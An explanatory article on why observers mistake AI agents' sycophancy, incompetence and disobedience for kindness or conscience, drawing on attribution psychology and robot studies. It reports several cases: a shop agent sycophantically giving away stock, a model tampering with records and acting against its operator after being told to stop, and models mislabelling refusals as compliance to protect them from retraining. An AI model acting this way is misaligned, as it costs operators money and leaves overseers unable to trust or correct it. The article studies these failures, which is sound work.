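# When AI agents' failures to follow instructions are mistaken for moral virtue

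## What it means to call an AI agent kind

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps, such as sending email or setting prices. Observers often describe agents in moral terms, as generous for giving something away or principled for turning down an order. These descriptions are sometimes right, but an agent that does its job badly, or gives in to whoever is talking to it, can behave for a while exactly like one with a settled tendency to help people. Correspondence bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to infer a matching disposition from behaviour that the situation could explain. The opposite mistake is just as serious, because an observer who explains away every kind act will fail to recognise an agent that does reliably treat people well.

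Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of a small shop and tells it to make a profit. A customer writes that she has had a terrible week and asks for a free bar of chocolate. The agent says it is sorry to hear that and sets the price to zero. Two of her colleagues read the exchange and call the agent generous.

The colleagues may be right that the agent was kind. It may tend to help people in difficulty, and have given the chocolate away because the customer was having a terrible week. Sycophancy, which means pleasing or agreeing with the person present at the expense of accuracy, duty or other people's interests, would explain the gift equally well. In that case, a cheerful customer who pushed as hard would have got the chocolate too. The agent may also have been incompetent, meaning that it lacked the skill, memory, information or tools to do what the company asked. Perhaps it had lost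 track of the instruction about profit, or had no record of what chocolate costs. Or the company may have told the agent to give every new customer one free item, in which case the gift was a promotion that the colleagues mistook for kindness.

Something close to this happened in 2025, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the system prompt, or standing instructions, which told the model "Your task is to generate profits". Staff nevertheless talked the agent into giving them discount codes on Slack, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Anthropic has speculated that training as a helpful assistant made the model far too willing to grant requests. The agent was certainly incompetent as well, since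 it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up and priced metal cubes below what they had cost. In a later phase, with better tools and revised instructions, its sourcing and pricing improved a great deal, yet Anthropic found that the same "eagerness to please" still left it open to staff who set out to exploit it. Better tools should have fixed a simple lack of skill, so this suggests that sycophancy caused at least some of the gifts.

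### Operators and compliance failures

The operator is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent is meant to carry out. In the invented shop, the operator is the company, not the customer, however sympathetic. A compliance failure is behaviour that falls short of or goes against the operator's legitimate instructions, whatever its cause.

The phrase "whatever its cause" separates what the agent did from whether it acted well, a distinction that is hard to maintain. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave AI models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had followed its operator's instructions. Although it clearly had not, Claude Mythos Preview answered "compliant" in 27.8% of calls when the prompt stated no consequence for the label. In the wrong labels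 of this kind that the researchers inspected, the reasoning usually treated the refusal as obedience to some higher instruction or safety norm. The rate of "compliant" labels rose to 85.6% when the prompt warned that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals out of future models.

"Legitimate" also narrows the term. An agent that declines to forge board minutes has not failed its operator in this sense, because no operator is entitled to the forgery. Where the instruction was legitimate, failures of several kinds have a flattering reading:

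| Compliance failure | What it might look like in the shop | Virtue it resembles | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in | A customer presses for a discount and gets it | Generosity | A tendency to agree with whoever is writing |
| Failing at a task | The agent overlooks a customer's offer to pay far above the list price | Innocence or honesty | No grasp of margins, or missing cost data |
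| Refusing | The agent will not carry out a lawful price rise | Conscience | A rule applied too broadly |
| Resisting the operator | The owner raises a price and the agent quietly puts it back | Loyalty or courage | A misreading of the situation, or a heroic role familiar from stories |

An AI agent running a real shop for Anthropic failed at its task when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. A charitable onlooker could mistake that failure for a lack of greed.

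### Disposition as a matter of behaviour

Calling the shop agent generous means that it has a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, and not just that it gave away one bar of chocolate. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, use "disposition" in much the same way, for the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts.

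A stable disposition can produce different behaviour in different situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends while keeping the same values, so that persona and situation together predict the behaviour. A generous shopkeeper can likewise turn down a reseller who wants forty free bars. But a disposition does rule out behaviour that varies widely when nothing relevant has changed. Lynch and colleagues ran a simulation in which a founder conceals a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, tampered with company records in ways that could hide evidence against the founder. In one run, it warned the investors from the founder's own laptop after he had told it to stop acting, and someone who read only that transcript might call the model brave.

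Instructions can also outweigh a model's own tendencies. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five language models with five persona prompts, including "empathetic" and "corporate", and scored all 25 combinations on a measure of value alignment. The persona prompt accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. This split depends on how much the chosen personas differ, but it makes an unseen instruction a serious possible explanation for an agent's behavior when an onlooker has not read the prompt. The model's 21% share is some evidence that models also have tendencies that persist across prompts.

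None of this requires a view on whether an agent feels anything. Philosophers have long defended similar accounts of human minds. On the position that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls narrow dispositionalism, to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances, with no appeal to conscious experience. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, asks for more, holding that character needs a form of bodily regulation, continuity over time and an integrated model of the self, and that evaluators' approval of outputs does not establish it. Whether language models have dispositions in any such fuller sense remains in dispute. A behavioural definition is enough to begin with because the operator needs to know what the agent will do next, and the rival explanations of the free chocolate lead to different predictions. Zare, too, asks for evidence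 that value-sensitive dispositions hold steady when conditions and incentives change, and much of that evidence has to come from behaviour.

### How training can produce kind-sounding behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that doing this well requires the model to simulate the people and characters in the text. In their example, an early-stage model continues a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, and the model has David write a lukewarm reference. They argue that later training selects and refines one of these many characters, the Assistant. They report that Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests and joy when a difficult debugging task succeeds,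 and they know of nothing in the later training that would directly reward this. More likely, the model predicts that a person in the Assistant's position would talk that way. The shop's agent may tell the customer "I'm sorry to hear that" for the same reason, because a decent shopkeeper would say it next. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely this explains AI behaviour.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification as parts of the later training. In the feedback stage, raters compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to score answers as the raters would, and developers adjust the language model towards high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens if the scores favour agreement. In the idealised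 case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores one point above every correction, and β is 1, training raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 to about 0.68. The model then agrees about 40% of the time, without being instructed to flatter users. The effect nearly disappears if the model was already almost certain to correct the user.

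Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user had signalled a wrong belief or challenged the model's answer, and had the reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Where the corrections scored higher, choosing the best-scoring answers reduced sycophancy, so human ratings do not push towards agreement in every case. Unlike the users in these prompts, a customer asking for free chocolate is not asserting anything false, so applying the result to the shop is an inference, though a natural one.

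Developers also train character deliberately. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, had another model play the persona to supply example answers, and then trained the target model further on its own reflections and its conversations with itself. The personas included a "loving" one that validates feelings, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths, and a "sycophantic" one that always agrees. The trained personas withstood attempts to break them better than personas created only by a prompt, which suggests that such training can instil something more lasting than a role. However, the training changed the model's manner most. When asked where to buy steroids, the original version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, declined in one short sentence, while the caring version declined and gently suggested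 healthier approaches.

### Kind wording, kind action, kind motive

The two steroid refusals are worded differently but do almost the same thing for the person asking. Wording is the easiest to produce of the signs that onlookers rely on, and models' descriptions of themselves are a particularly poor guide to their behavior. Taubenfeld and colleagues turned items from psychological questionnaires into more than two thousand realistic dilemmas and compared how 25 models described themselves with what they advised. Models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive course, and how they act may differ again from what they advise.

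A kind action leaves somebody better off, as the free chocolate did. But it also left the company worse off, so it is odd to call the agent generous, since people usually reserve that word for those who give away what is theirs. A cashier who handed out the owner's stock would get a more mixed reaction. An action can also be kind without kind wording. For example, an agent might curtly refuse to give a customer free chocolate and then track down a refund that she did not know she was owed.

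In behavioural terms, an agent's motive is the consideration its act depended on. If the agent would still have cut the price to zero had the customer asked just as insistently without mentioning her difficult week, then her trouble was not the reason, however warm the reply. An agent can also act clumsily from a kind motive. If it responds to someone's need but sends the wrong item, an observer who looks only at results will wrongly conclude that it lacks a good disposition.

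### Who makes the judgment, and what depends on it

Users are the first to judge whether an AI agent is kind, and they judge it while it is doing them favours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and launched the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later and has since called the launch the wrong decision.

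Bystanders and journalists often have less evidence, perhaps a single striking exchange without the system prompt. Researchers can design their own tests, though some also reach a verdict quickly. Future of Being Human's *What’s Grok 4’s “Moral Character”?* appeared the week the model launched. It was based on a long series of questions about an imaginary off-Earth scenario, which the author had devised to stop the model from simply telling him what he wanted to hear.

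All these observers bring habits from judging people. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes social psychology research which finds that people judge one another on warmth and competence, and treat warmth, which includes kindness and trustworthiness, as a matter of moral character. If a shop agent gives away chocolate because it cannot keep track of its costs, it has a competence problem, but onlookers may well interpret the giveaway as warmth.

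Beliefs about an AI's motives already affect what work people are willing to give it. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a study of 302 participants in which one group considered AI for upholding moral standards and another considered it for making moral decisions. The first group rated their preference for AI at 46.89 on average, and the second at 34.47. In the first group, 35% mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the second.

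An operator usually has to decide how much authority to give the agent. A company that mistakes the free chocolate for a sign of good character might let the agent approve refunds or manage supplier accounts. If the cause was sycophancy, the agent will give the next persistent stranger something much more valuable. Lynch and colleagues urge developers to measure and mitigate the failures they found before giving agents more authority. A company that makes the opposite mistake, and treats a real tendency to look after customers as a fault, may train it away or replace the agent with one that serves those customers worse.

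## Why observers read character into behaviour

The colleagues who called the shop agent generous were judging it as people routinely judge one another. In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), the psychologist Fritz Heider wrote that people attribute what someone does either to the person or to the circumstances. He thought that they look for lasting traits because traits let them predict and control their world. A customer who knows that a shopkeeper is generous can guess how he will react to a broken jar. But Heider also saw that behaviour is so vivid that it "tends to engulf the total field", and people overlook the circumstances. A chat transcript probably makes this worse, since it prominently displays the agent's words but often not its instructions.

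### When an act reveals something about the actor

In *From Acts to Dispositions* (1965), Edward Jones and Keith Davis worked out when an observer learns something about a person from an act. Russell (1992) explains in *The Correspondence Bias* that, under their theory of correspondent inference, the observer must first establish that the actor was able to perform the act and knew what would follow from it, because otherwise there is no intention to interpret. This check is easy to skip. An agent that set the price of chocolate to zero with no record of what chocolate costs may fail the check, because it did not knowingly give up the company's money.

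If the act was intentional, the observer should ask whether the actor had a choice. If a company orders its agent to give every new customer a free item and the agent does so, the company learns only that the agent follows orders.

The observer should also compare the act with what the actor could have done instead, because effects that both options share cannot explain the choice between them. Suppose the agent could send an unhappy customer either a refund or a replacement of equal value. Both would please her and cost the company the same, so choosing the refund is no evidence of concern for her. If only the refund ends the conversation quickly, the choice may show that the agent prefers short conversations. Jones and Davis called effects that only one option has "noncommon" and argued that the fewer there are, the more clearly the act points to a particular reason.

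Finally, observers learn little about an actor's character from an act that almost anyone would perform. Jones and Davis built this into their definition of a correspondent inference, which becomes stronger the further it places the actor from the observer's idea of the average person. In that sense, "the agent is generous" means it is more generous than others would have been in its place. A disposition is a broader idea, since an agent can have a stable tendency to help even if every competing model shares it. The definition also makes it hard to choose a comparison for an AI agent, since giving away stock is unusual for a human shopkeeper but may be quite ordinary for a language model.

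Jones and Davis expected that observers would tend to judge an actor favourably when the act advances their own goals, especially if they believe the actor meant to benefit them. This describes the customer eating the free chocolate, but not the company that paid for it.

### Essays written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested the theory on students at Duke University. In their first experiment, 51 students read a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba. The exam question at the top had told the writer to defend Castro or criticise him, or had let the writer choose. The readers then filled in an attitude questionnaire as they thought the writer honestly would, scored from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for). The readers' own attitudes averaged about 32. A second experiment, with 97 students, presented the essay as the opening of a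 college debate in which the team's adviser had either assigned the side or let the writer choose. The table gives the average attitude readers attributed to the writer.

| Essay | Experiment 1, writer chose | Experiment 1, side assigned | Experiment 2, writer chose | Experiment 2, side assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Castro | 59.62 | 44.10 | 57.67 | 41.33 |
| Against Castro | 17.38 | 22.87 | 22.89 | 23.74 |

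The theory predicted that choice would matter more when the writer took the unpopular side, and in the second experiment it did. Knowing that the writer had chosen his side added 16 points to the rating of a defender of Castro, but made almost no difference to the rating of a critic. A student who defends Castro on his instructor's orders shows little about what he thinks. Surprisingly, readers still rated him above a student ordered to criticise Castro, by 21 points in the first experiment and almost 18 in the second. They knew the assigned defender had little choice, and on average rated his freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

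To make the constraint more vivid, Jones and Harris had some readers write an assigned essay themselves first, but this had no systematic effect. Their third experiment used recorded speeches about racial segregation, and the experimenter handed the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. Listeners still attributed the assigned view to the speaker.

In the second experiment, some readers saw an essay that gave both sides, although the adviser had told the writer to attack Castro. They rated the writer's attitude at about 40, roughly the same as other readers rated a writer who had defended Castro under orders. When the adviser had asked for a defence and got the same balanced essay, the rating fell to 33. Readers treated half-hearted obedience as a sign of the opposite conviction, although a writer might also hedge because he cannot think of enough arguments. Similarly, if an agent told to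 raise prices updates only half the catalogue, onlookers may decide that it sympathises with the customers when it merely failed to update the rest.

Readers' own opinions also seem to have influenced the attitude they attributed to the writer. Among the seven who judged an assigned defence of Castro without first writing an essay, the two attitudes correlated at 0.93. The sample is tiny and the third experiment gave a less clear pattern, but people who see an agent refuse an order they dislike may similarly credit it with their own reasons.

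### The quiz game

In the essay studies, observers knew about the constraint. In 1977 Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz designed a quiz in which the constraint was just as public but much harder to notice. They randomly made one student in each pair the questioner and the other the contestant. The questioner wrote ten difficult general-knowledge questions on any subjects they liked, and the contestant got many wrong. Contestants then rated the questioners as more knowledgeable than themselves, and onlookers in a second experiment also rated the questioners higher. Questioners, who knew how many subjects they had avoided, saw no such difference.

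Operators give some agents similar advantages when they configure them. Two shops might use the same model, but one lets its agent refund up to $50 without approval and the other allows no refunds. Customers comparing the two will probably find the first agent more caring, because the permission that made it seem so doesn't appear in the conversation.

### Trait first, situation later

People can know about a constraint and still fail to allow for it when they judge character. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988), in *On Cognitive Busyness*, explained this by dividing the judgment into three steps. The observer identifies the act (the agent is giving away chocolate), infers a trait (the agent is generous), and only then corrects for the situation (the company may have told it to). Correction takes more attention than the earlier steps, so a distracted observer tends to stop after inferring the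 trait.

In one experiment, people watched a silent video of a woman who looked nervous while talking to a stranger. Subtitles named the topics, which were either harmless, such as hobbies, or embarrassing, such as her sexual fantasies. Viewers who only watched the video made allowances for the embarrassing topics and rated her as a less anxious person than when the topics were harmless. Viewers who had to rehearse a list of words at the same time rated her as equally anxious either way. This happened even when the list consisted of the topics themselves, so these viewers had memorised the information that excused her nerves but did not use it. Likewise, a reviewer working quickly through two hundred transcripts may know the system prompt by heart and still conclude that the agent was generous.

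In the correction step, observers apply what Harold Kelley called the discounting principle. They become less confident in one cause of an act when another sufficient cause is present. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) compares this to watching a balloon rise on a windy day. The wind may be enough to lift it, so the observer should not conclude that it contains helium. Kelley also held that people find causes by seeing what an act varies with, which takes more than one observation.

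Observers can start with either the person or the situation. Douglas Krull found in 1993 that people who want to understand a situation judge it first and then correct for the person. If something distracts them, they attribute too much of the behaviour to the circumstances. An auditor who starts every case by asking what the agent had been told to do may therefore explain away a real tendency to help.

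### Four ways to misread a transcript

Gilbert and Malone argue that correspondence bias has four causes, although psychologists had been looking for just one. The simplest is that the observer does not know about the constraint. An observer cannot learn about the debate coach from reading an essay, or about a promotion for new customers from reading the chocolate exchange. Even an observer who has the full instructions may not know how the situation looked to the actor. Gilbert and Malone imagine a homeowner who shoots Santa Claus after mistaking him for an armed intruder. To judge the homeowner fairly, a juror has to forget that the victim was Santa. Similarly, a reader may admire the free chocolate because he thinks the customer was a stranger, when the agent had mistaken her for an employee entitled to a free snack. The gift may also seem foolish to a reader who knows that she invented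 her terrible week, although the agent had only her message to go on.

Observers can also know about the pressure on someone and still misjudge how most people respond to it. When Steven Sherman asked students in 1980 whether they would write an essay against their own views for an experimenter, nearly three quarters predicted that they would not, although people in such experiments almost always agree. People reading an agent's transcript are likely to ask what they would have done in its place. A reader who would need a very good reason to give away stock assumes that the agent had one, but the agent may have given in because it was asked politely three times.

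Observers who misjudge the pressure on someone can also overlook a good disposition. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. Observers underestimate how many obeyed, so they assume the minority who refused did what anyone would do. Similarly, if most AI models comply with a fraudulent order, an observer who assumes they would all refuse will infer too little about the disposition of one that refuses.

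Knowing the situation can even cause a mistake, because it changes what the observer sees. In 1976 Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel showed people a silent film of a woman being interviewed. Viewers who learned only afterwards that the questions were about sex made allowances for her, and judged her a less anxious person than did viewers who thought the topic was politics. Viewers who knew in advance that the topic was sex judged her more anxious. They expected her to be nervous, so they saw more nervousness in her ambiguous gestures, and some of it remained after they allowed for the questions. Similarly, a reader who expects an agent to comfort a distraught customer may see deep compassion in "I'm sorry to hear that", and still credit the agent with some of it after allowing for routine politeness.

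The remaining cause, the unfinished correction that Gilbert and colleagues found in distracted viewers, may be the easiest to address. *Correspondence Bias*, a study of how people differ in this tendency and how to reduce it, found that making information about the situation easier to process improved the judgments of those most prone to the bias. A company could apply this by showing reviewers the relevant line of the system prompt beside the act it might explain.

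### Why one lie outweighs one kindness

Observers weigh behaviour differently depending on the trait they are judging. Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer argued in 1979 that people expect different ranges of behaviour from good people and from skilled people. They expect an honest person to tell the truth nearly all the time, and a dishonest person to lie only when it is useful. One lie is therefore much stronger evidence of dishonesty than one true statement is of honesty. For skill, success is more revealing than failure, because a strong chess player can lose through carelessness but a beginner cannot produce a brilliant win. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston developed this account in the 1980s, and found that bad acts carried more weight than good ones in judgments of morality, while successes carried more weight than failures in judgments of ability.

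*Who knows what?*, by Mercier, Morin and colleagues, presents a model that can be used to calculate how much a quiz answer reveals about ability. A person with knowledge θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability Φ((θ − β)/ε), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ε measures how much luck is involved. Suppose ε is 1 and the question is two units harder than the average person's level. An expert whose knowledge exactly matches the difficulty gets it right 50% of the time, and an average person about 2% of the time. A correct answer is then about 22 times as likely to come from the expert, whereas a wrong answer is only about twice as likely to come from the average person. On a very easy question the pattern reverses, and a wrong answer becomes the more informative one. When Mercier and colleagues showed people a single answer and asked how the same person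 would do on other questions, the predictions fitted this model better than they fitted simpler rules of thumb.

These are sensible habits for judging people, but they can mislead someone judging an agent. Someone who reads one excellent email may infer that the agent is capable, and so assume it cannot have overlooked the price of chocolate. That assumption meets Jones and Davis's requirement that the actor knew what it was doing, so the gift looks deliberate. Yet the agent in Anthropic's shop could hold a fluent conversation while telling customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The weight people give to bad acts can also be unfair to an agent. They may judge it harshly for lying about a delivery when it had only lost track of the order.

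In 2004 Reeder and colleagues compared reactions to people who helped freely, because their role required it, or for selfish reasons. Observers thought better of the required helper than of the selfish one, although strict discounting would treat them alike, since each had a sufficient reason other than kindness. Someone who is required to help may also be kind, but a selfish motive makes kindness a less likely explanation. An agent that refunds late parcels because of company policy may therefore keep its reputation for decency, but lose it if people learn that it refunds only customers who are about to rate it. The operator should still be careful with that good reputation, because the policy alone would have produced the refunds.

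### How much of this is error

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'*, challenge the assumption that observers in these experiments reason badly. A student ordered to defend Castro still chooses some of the wording, so the essay may reflect the student's opinions. Suppose a fifth of students support Castro, and 90% of supporters and 60% of opponents write a wholehearted essay when ordered to defend him. A reader of a wholehearted essay should then raise the chance that its writer is a supporter from 20% to about 27%. A half-hearted essay should lower it to about 6%. Jones and Harris's readers also moved in this direction when a writer hedged.

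How far the readers should have shifted their ratings depends on how well Castro's opponents can defend him when they have to. If they do it as convincingly as his supporters, the essay gives no information about the writer's attitude, and the whole gap in ratings between assigned essays is a mistake. Jones and Harris thought their readers gave the essays too much weight, but they had invented the writers, so there were no true attitudes to check the ratings against.

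Walker, Christenfeld and Vul similarly argue in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist* that observers' judgments of the quiz game are reasonable. Inventing ten hard questions demonstrates some knowledge, even if the contestant never got the chance to do the same. Russell varied the game with 100 students and found that the questioner's advantage disappeared when someone else had supplied the questions and the contestant answered six correctly. This is the expected result if observers are responding to the evidence they have, though they still cannot see what the contestant would have asked.

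Observers can also discount too much, and Gilbert and Malone describe several examples. In a 1958 study by Lloyd Strickland, people gave a watchful supervisor too much of the credit for an employee's honest work. In a study by Gilbert and Silvera, people received help with anagrams they would have solved perfectly without it, and observers who allowed for the help underrated the solvers. Distracted observers, who were less able to make this correction, judged the solvers more accurately. Similarly, an agent instructed to be considerate might have been considerate without the instruction.

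Some circumstances create the trait that they seem to explain away. Gilbert and Malone point out that it would be absurd to say that a child who has been beaten for ten years is not really fearful and has only been in a frightening situation. Training is a lasting influence of this kind. If an agent helps people only because its developers trained it to, that explains where its disposition came from but gives no reason to deny that it has one. Another of Gilbert and Malone's exceptions applies less well to agents. They note that cautious people tend to become bankers, so a banker's caution is some guide to character even though the job demands it. An agent does not choose its job, so its role is weaker evidence of what it is like.

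In 1977 Ross called the tendency to underestimate situations the fundamental attribution error. Many writers use that term interchangeably with correspondence bias, but Bertram Gawronski argued in 2004 for keeping them apart. The fundamental attribution error is a mistaken belief about how much situations matter, while correspondence bias is a habit of inferring character from behaviour, which people can have without holding that belief. Snyder and Frankel's viewers, for example, judged a woman to be anxious because they thought questions about sex were upsetting. Gawronski considered correspondence bias well established but found much weaker evidence that people generally underestimate situations. If he is right, reminding transcript reviewers that circumstances matter will often be useless, because they already think so.

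The basic findings have replicated well. According to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, researchers reproduced the essay result for more than 30 years, mostly with American students, and others have since tried the design with robots. *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996) reproduced the quiz result in Australia, but suggested that contestants may praise the questioner partly out of modesty. These studies don't show how often people make the error in ordinary life. Gilbert and Malone note that social psychologists deliberately pick situations whose power will surprise people, so a high error rate in their experiments doesn't tell us the rate elsewhere.

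Culture also affects the tendency. Joan Miller reported in 1984 that American adults explained other people's behaviour by their traits more often than Hindu adults in India did, and that the difference was much smaller among young children. In 1998 Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found that Korean and American students both read attitudes into assigned essays. When the students had first written an essay under the same orders, the Koreans made much more allowance for the constraint, while the Americans made hardly any, like the Duke students thirty years earlier. Asking reviewers to try the agent's job under its own instructions may therefore help some a lot and others very little.

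## What experiments show about judgments of machines

In the essay and quiz experiments, participants judged other people. People might judge a machine differently, because knowing that somebody programmed it should make outside influences hard to overlook. Edwards and Edwards (2022) tested this in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* by adapting Jones and Harris's design so that the speaker was either a person or a robot.

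### A robot gives a speech

Edwards and Edwards recruited 267 American adults online and showed them a one-minute video of a speech about legalising marijuana for medical use. The speaker was either a graduate research assistant or Pepper, SoftBank's humanoid robot, and both followed the same script at the same pace. The speech argued either for or against legalisation, with only a few words changed to reverse the meaning. About 91% of Americans supported legalisation, so the speech in favour expressed the popular view. The instructions told viewers either that the speaker had chosen this position or that it had been assigned. Edwards and Edwards excluded people who failed the checks or opposed legalisation, which left 231 participants.

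Viewers then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it). The averages below combine chosen and assigned speeches.

| Speaker | Popular speech | Unpopular speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 5.78 | 2.56 | 3.22 |
| Human | 5.52 | 3.89 | 1.63 |

Viewers inferred a matching attitude in both cases, and knowing that the speech was assigned did not reliably shrink the gap. But with only about thirty viewers for each of the eight versions, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction. Viewers were more confident that they knew the robot's real attitude than the human's (4.95 versus 4.42 out of 7), and they were just as confident about assigned speeches as about chosen ones.

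The robot therefore attracted the stronger bias, but nearly all of the difference came from the unpopular speech. Viewers rated the robot and the human about the same when the speech defended legalisation, but thought the robot was far more sincere than the human when the speech attacked it. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a human privately agreeing with the majority while arguing the other side than to imagine a robot doing so. Most onlookers like it when an agent gives away chocolate, so the popular speech is the closer comparison. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that machines get more undeserved credit for good conduct than people do.

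Viewers also rated their general impression of the speaker on eight scales, including how likable, trustworthy and caring it seemed. The human averaged 5.54 and the robot 4.92, although they had said the same things. The robot scored 3.90 when it had chosen the unpopular speech and 4.71 when it had been assigned it. The human's score did not depend on choice in this way. Viewers apparently took the robot's orders into account when deciding how much they liked it, but not when deciding what it believed.

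### Can the inference be wrong about a programmed machine?

Edwards and Edwards hesitate to call their viewers mistaken, for three reasons. Two also come up in the debate over the essay studies and apply equally to people. The third applies only to machines. Most people think beliefs and attitudes require inner experience, which present robots lack, so a robot has no private opinion that could differ from what its program makes it say. Viewers may have treated the robot's programming as both its situation and its character. If so, "it opposes legalisation" would mean only that someone had programmed the robot to oppose it. Edwards and Edwards offer this as a hypothesis, since they did not ask viewers what they meant.

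Other evidence suggests that people can judge a machine morally without believing that it feels anything. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 14 real AI systems and 12 other entities, each from a picture and a two-sentence description. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they rated a Tesla Full Self-Driving car about as high as a chimpanzee on moral agency, a measure that included whether it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Reminding people that an AI agent has no feelings may therefore do little to stop them calling it generous.

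The argument that viewers made no error works best for a machine with one fixed program, which does not quite describe Pepper. Edwards and Edwards programmed the robot to give both speeches, but each viewer saw only one. Anyone who expected it to keep opposing legalisation would have been wrong about the other video.

AI agents fit the argument even less well. An agent keeps its developer's training from one job to the next, but an operator can replace its system prompt in a minute. In the EigenBench comparison, persona prompts explained far more of the variation in scores than the underlying models did. An agent trained to be inclined to help customers may refuse every refund because the shop has told it to. Its conduct then differs from its disposition, even if "disposition" means only how it tends to behave. Changing the prompt would show that an observer who called the agent mean was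 wrong.

Whether the inference is a mistake also depends on what the observer wants to predict. A customer who calls the agent stingy will correctly expect her next request to fail, as long as the instructions stay the same. But the company needs to predict how the agent will behave with a new prompt or in another job, and the customer's experience is a poor guide to that.

### Kind and harsh feedback

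If people treat a robot's programming as its character, telling them about the programming shouldn't change their opinion of the robot much. Horstmann and Krämer, in *The fundamental attribution error in human-robot interaction*, had 394 people watch a short film about soil and then take a quiz with the robot Pepper. Participants believed they were talking to Pepper live, but they were watching recorded videos. The questions were deliberately difficult or ambiguous, such as how big grains of sand are. After every second question, Pepper either praised participants lavishly or insulted them, regardless of their answers. The researchers had told some participants that Pepper freely composed its own feedback, and others that a programmer had fixed the feedback in advance and Pepper had no choice.

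This information did affect some judgments. Participants who believed the feedback came from the robot itself thought the robot had more control over its actions, held it more responsible for what it said and considered it slightly more competent. Even so, they attributed little responsibility to the robot overall (an average of 1.73 on a five-point scale), and most seem to have held the programmers responsible.

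Horstmann and Krämer predicted that people would be more lenient towards a robot whose insults a programmer had written, but found no sign of this. Participants rated the harsh robot as much less sociable than the kind one, whichever explanation they had heard. The researchers take this as a sign of the fundamental attribution error. However, "cold" and "rude" can also describe how a robot behaves in conversation, no matter who wrote its lines, and Horstmann and Krämer note that the feedback probably affected these ratings directly. The same ambiguity arises when someone reads a transcript. "The agent was warm to this customer" may accurately describe the exchange even if there is not yet enough evidence that the agent is warm in general.

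The praise had mixed effects. People who believed the robot had composed the praise itself saw the robot as more of an independent agent, and people who saw it that way tended to like it more. But among people who attributed the same degree of agency to the robot, those who believed it had composed the praise were less willing to be friends with it and enjoyed the conversation less. Many participants said the praise did not match how well they thought they had done. Horstmann and Krämer suggest that people expected more accuracy from a robot that was judging them for itself. Praise from a machine can therefore make people view it less favorably if they can check whether the praise is accurate.

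### Nothing to gain

To work out why someone was kind, people often ask what that person stood to gain. Many people think an AI has nothing to gain, and *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* measured this belief. In one experiment, 299 people read about a bank that had put either an AI or one of its executives in charge of upholding its ethical standards. Both versions described the work identically. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.02 and the executive's at 4.36, and they thought better of the bank when it used the AI.

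However, changing the label from "executive" to "AI" also changed the incentives. In the story, the bank paid its executives according to profit, so the executive, unlike the AI, had a personal reason to overlook misconduct. Readers who were more suspicious of him may have been reasoning well. The experiment that compared upholding standards with making moral decisions did not include the executive. Its average answer slightly favoured a human over an AI, even for upholding standards.

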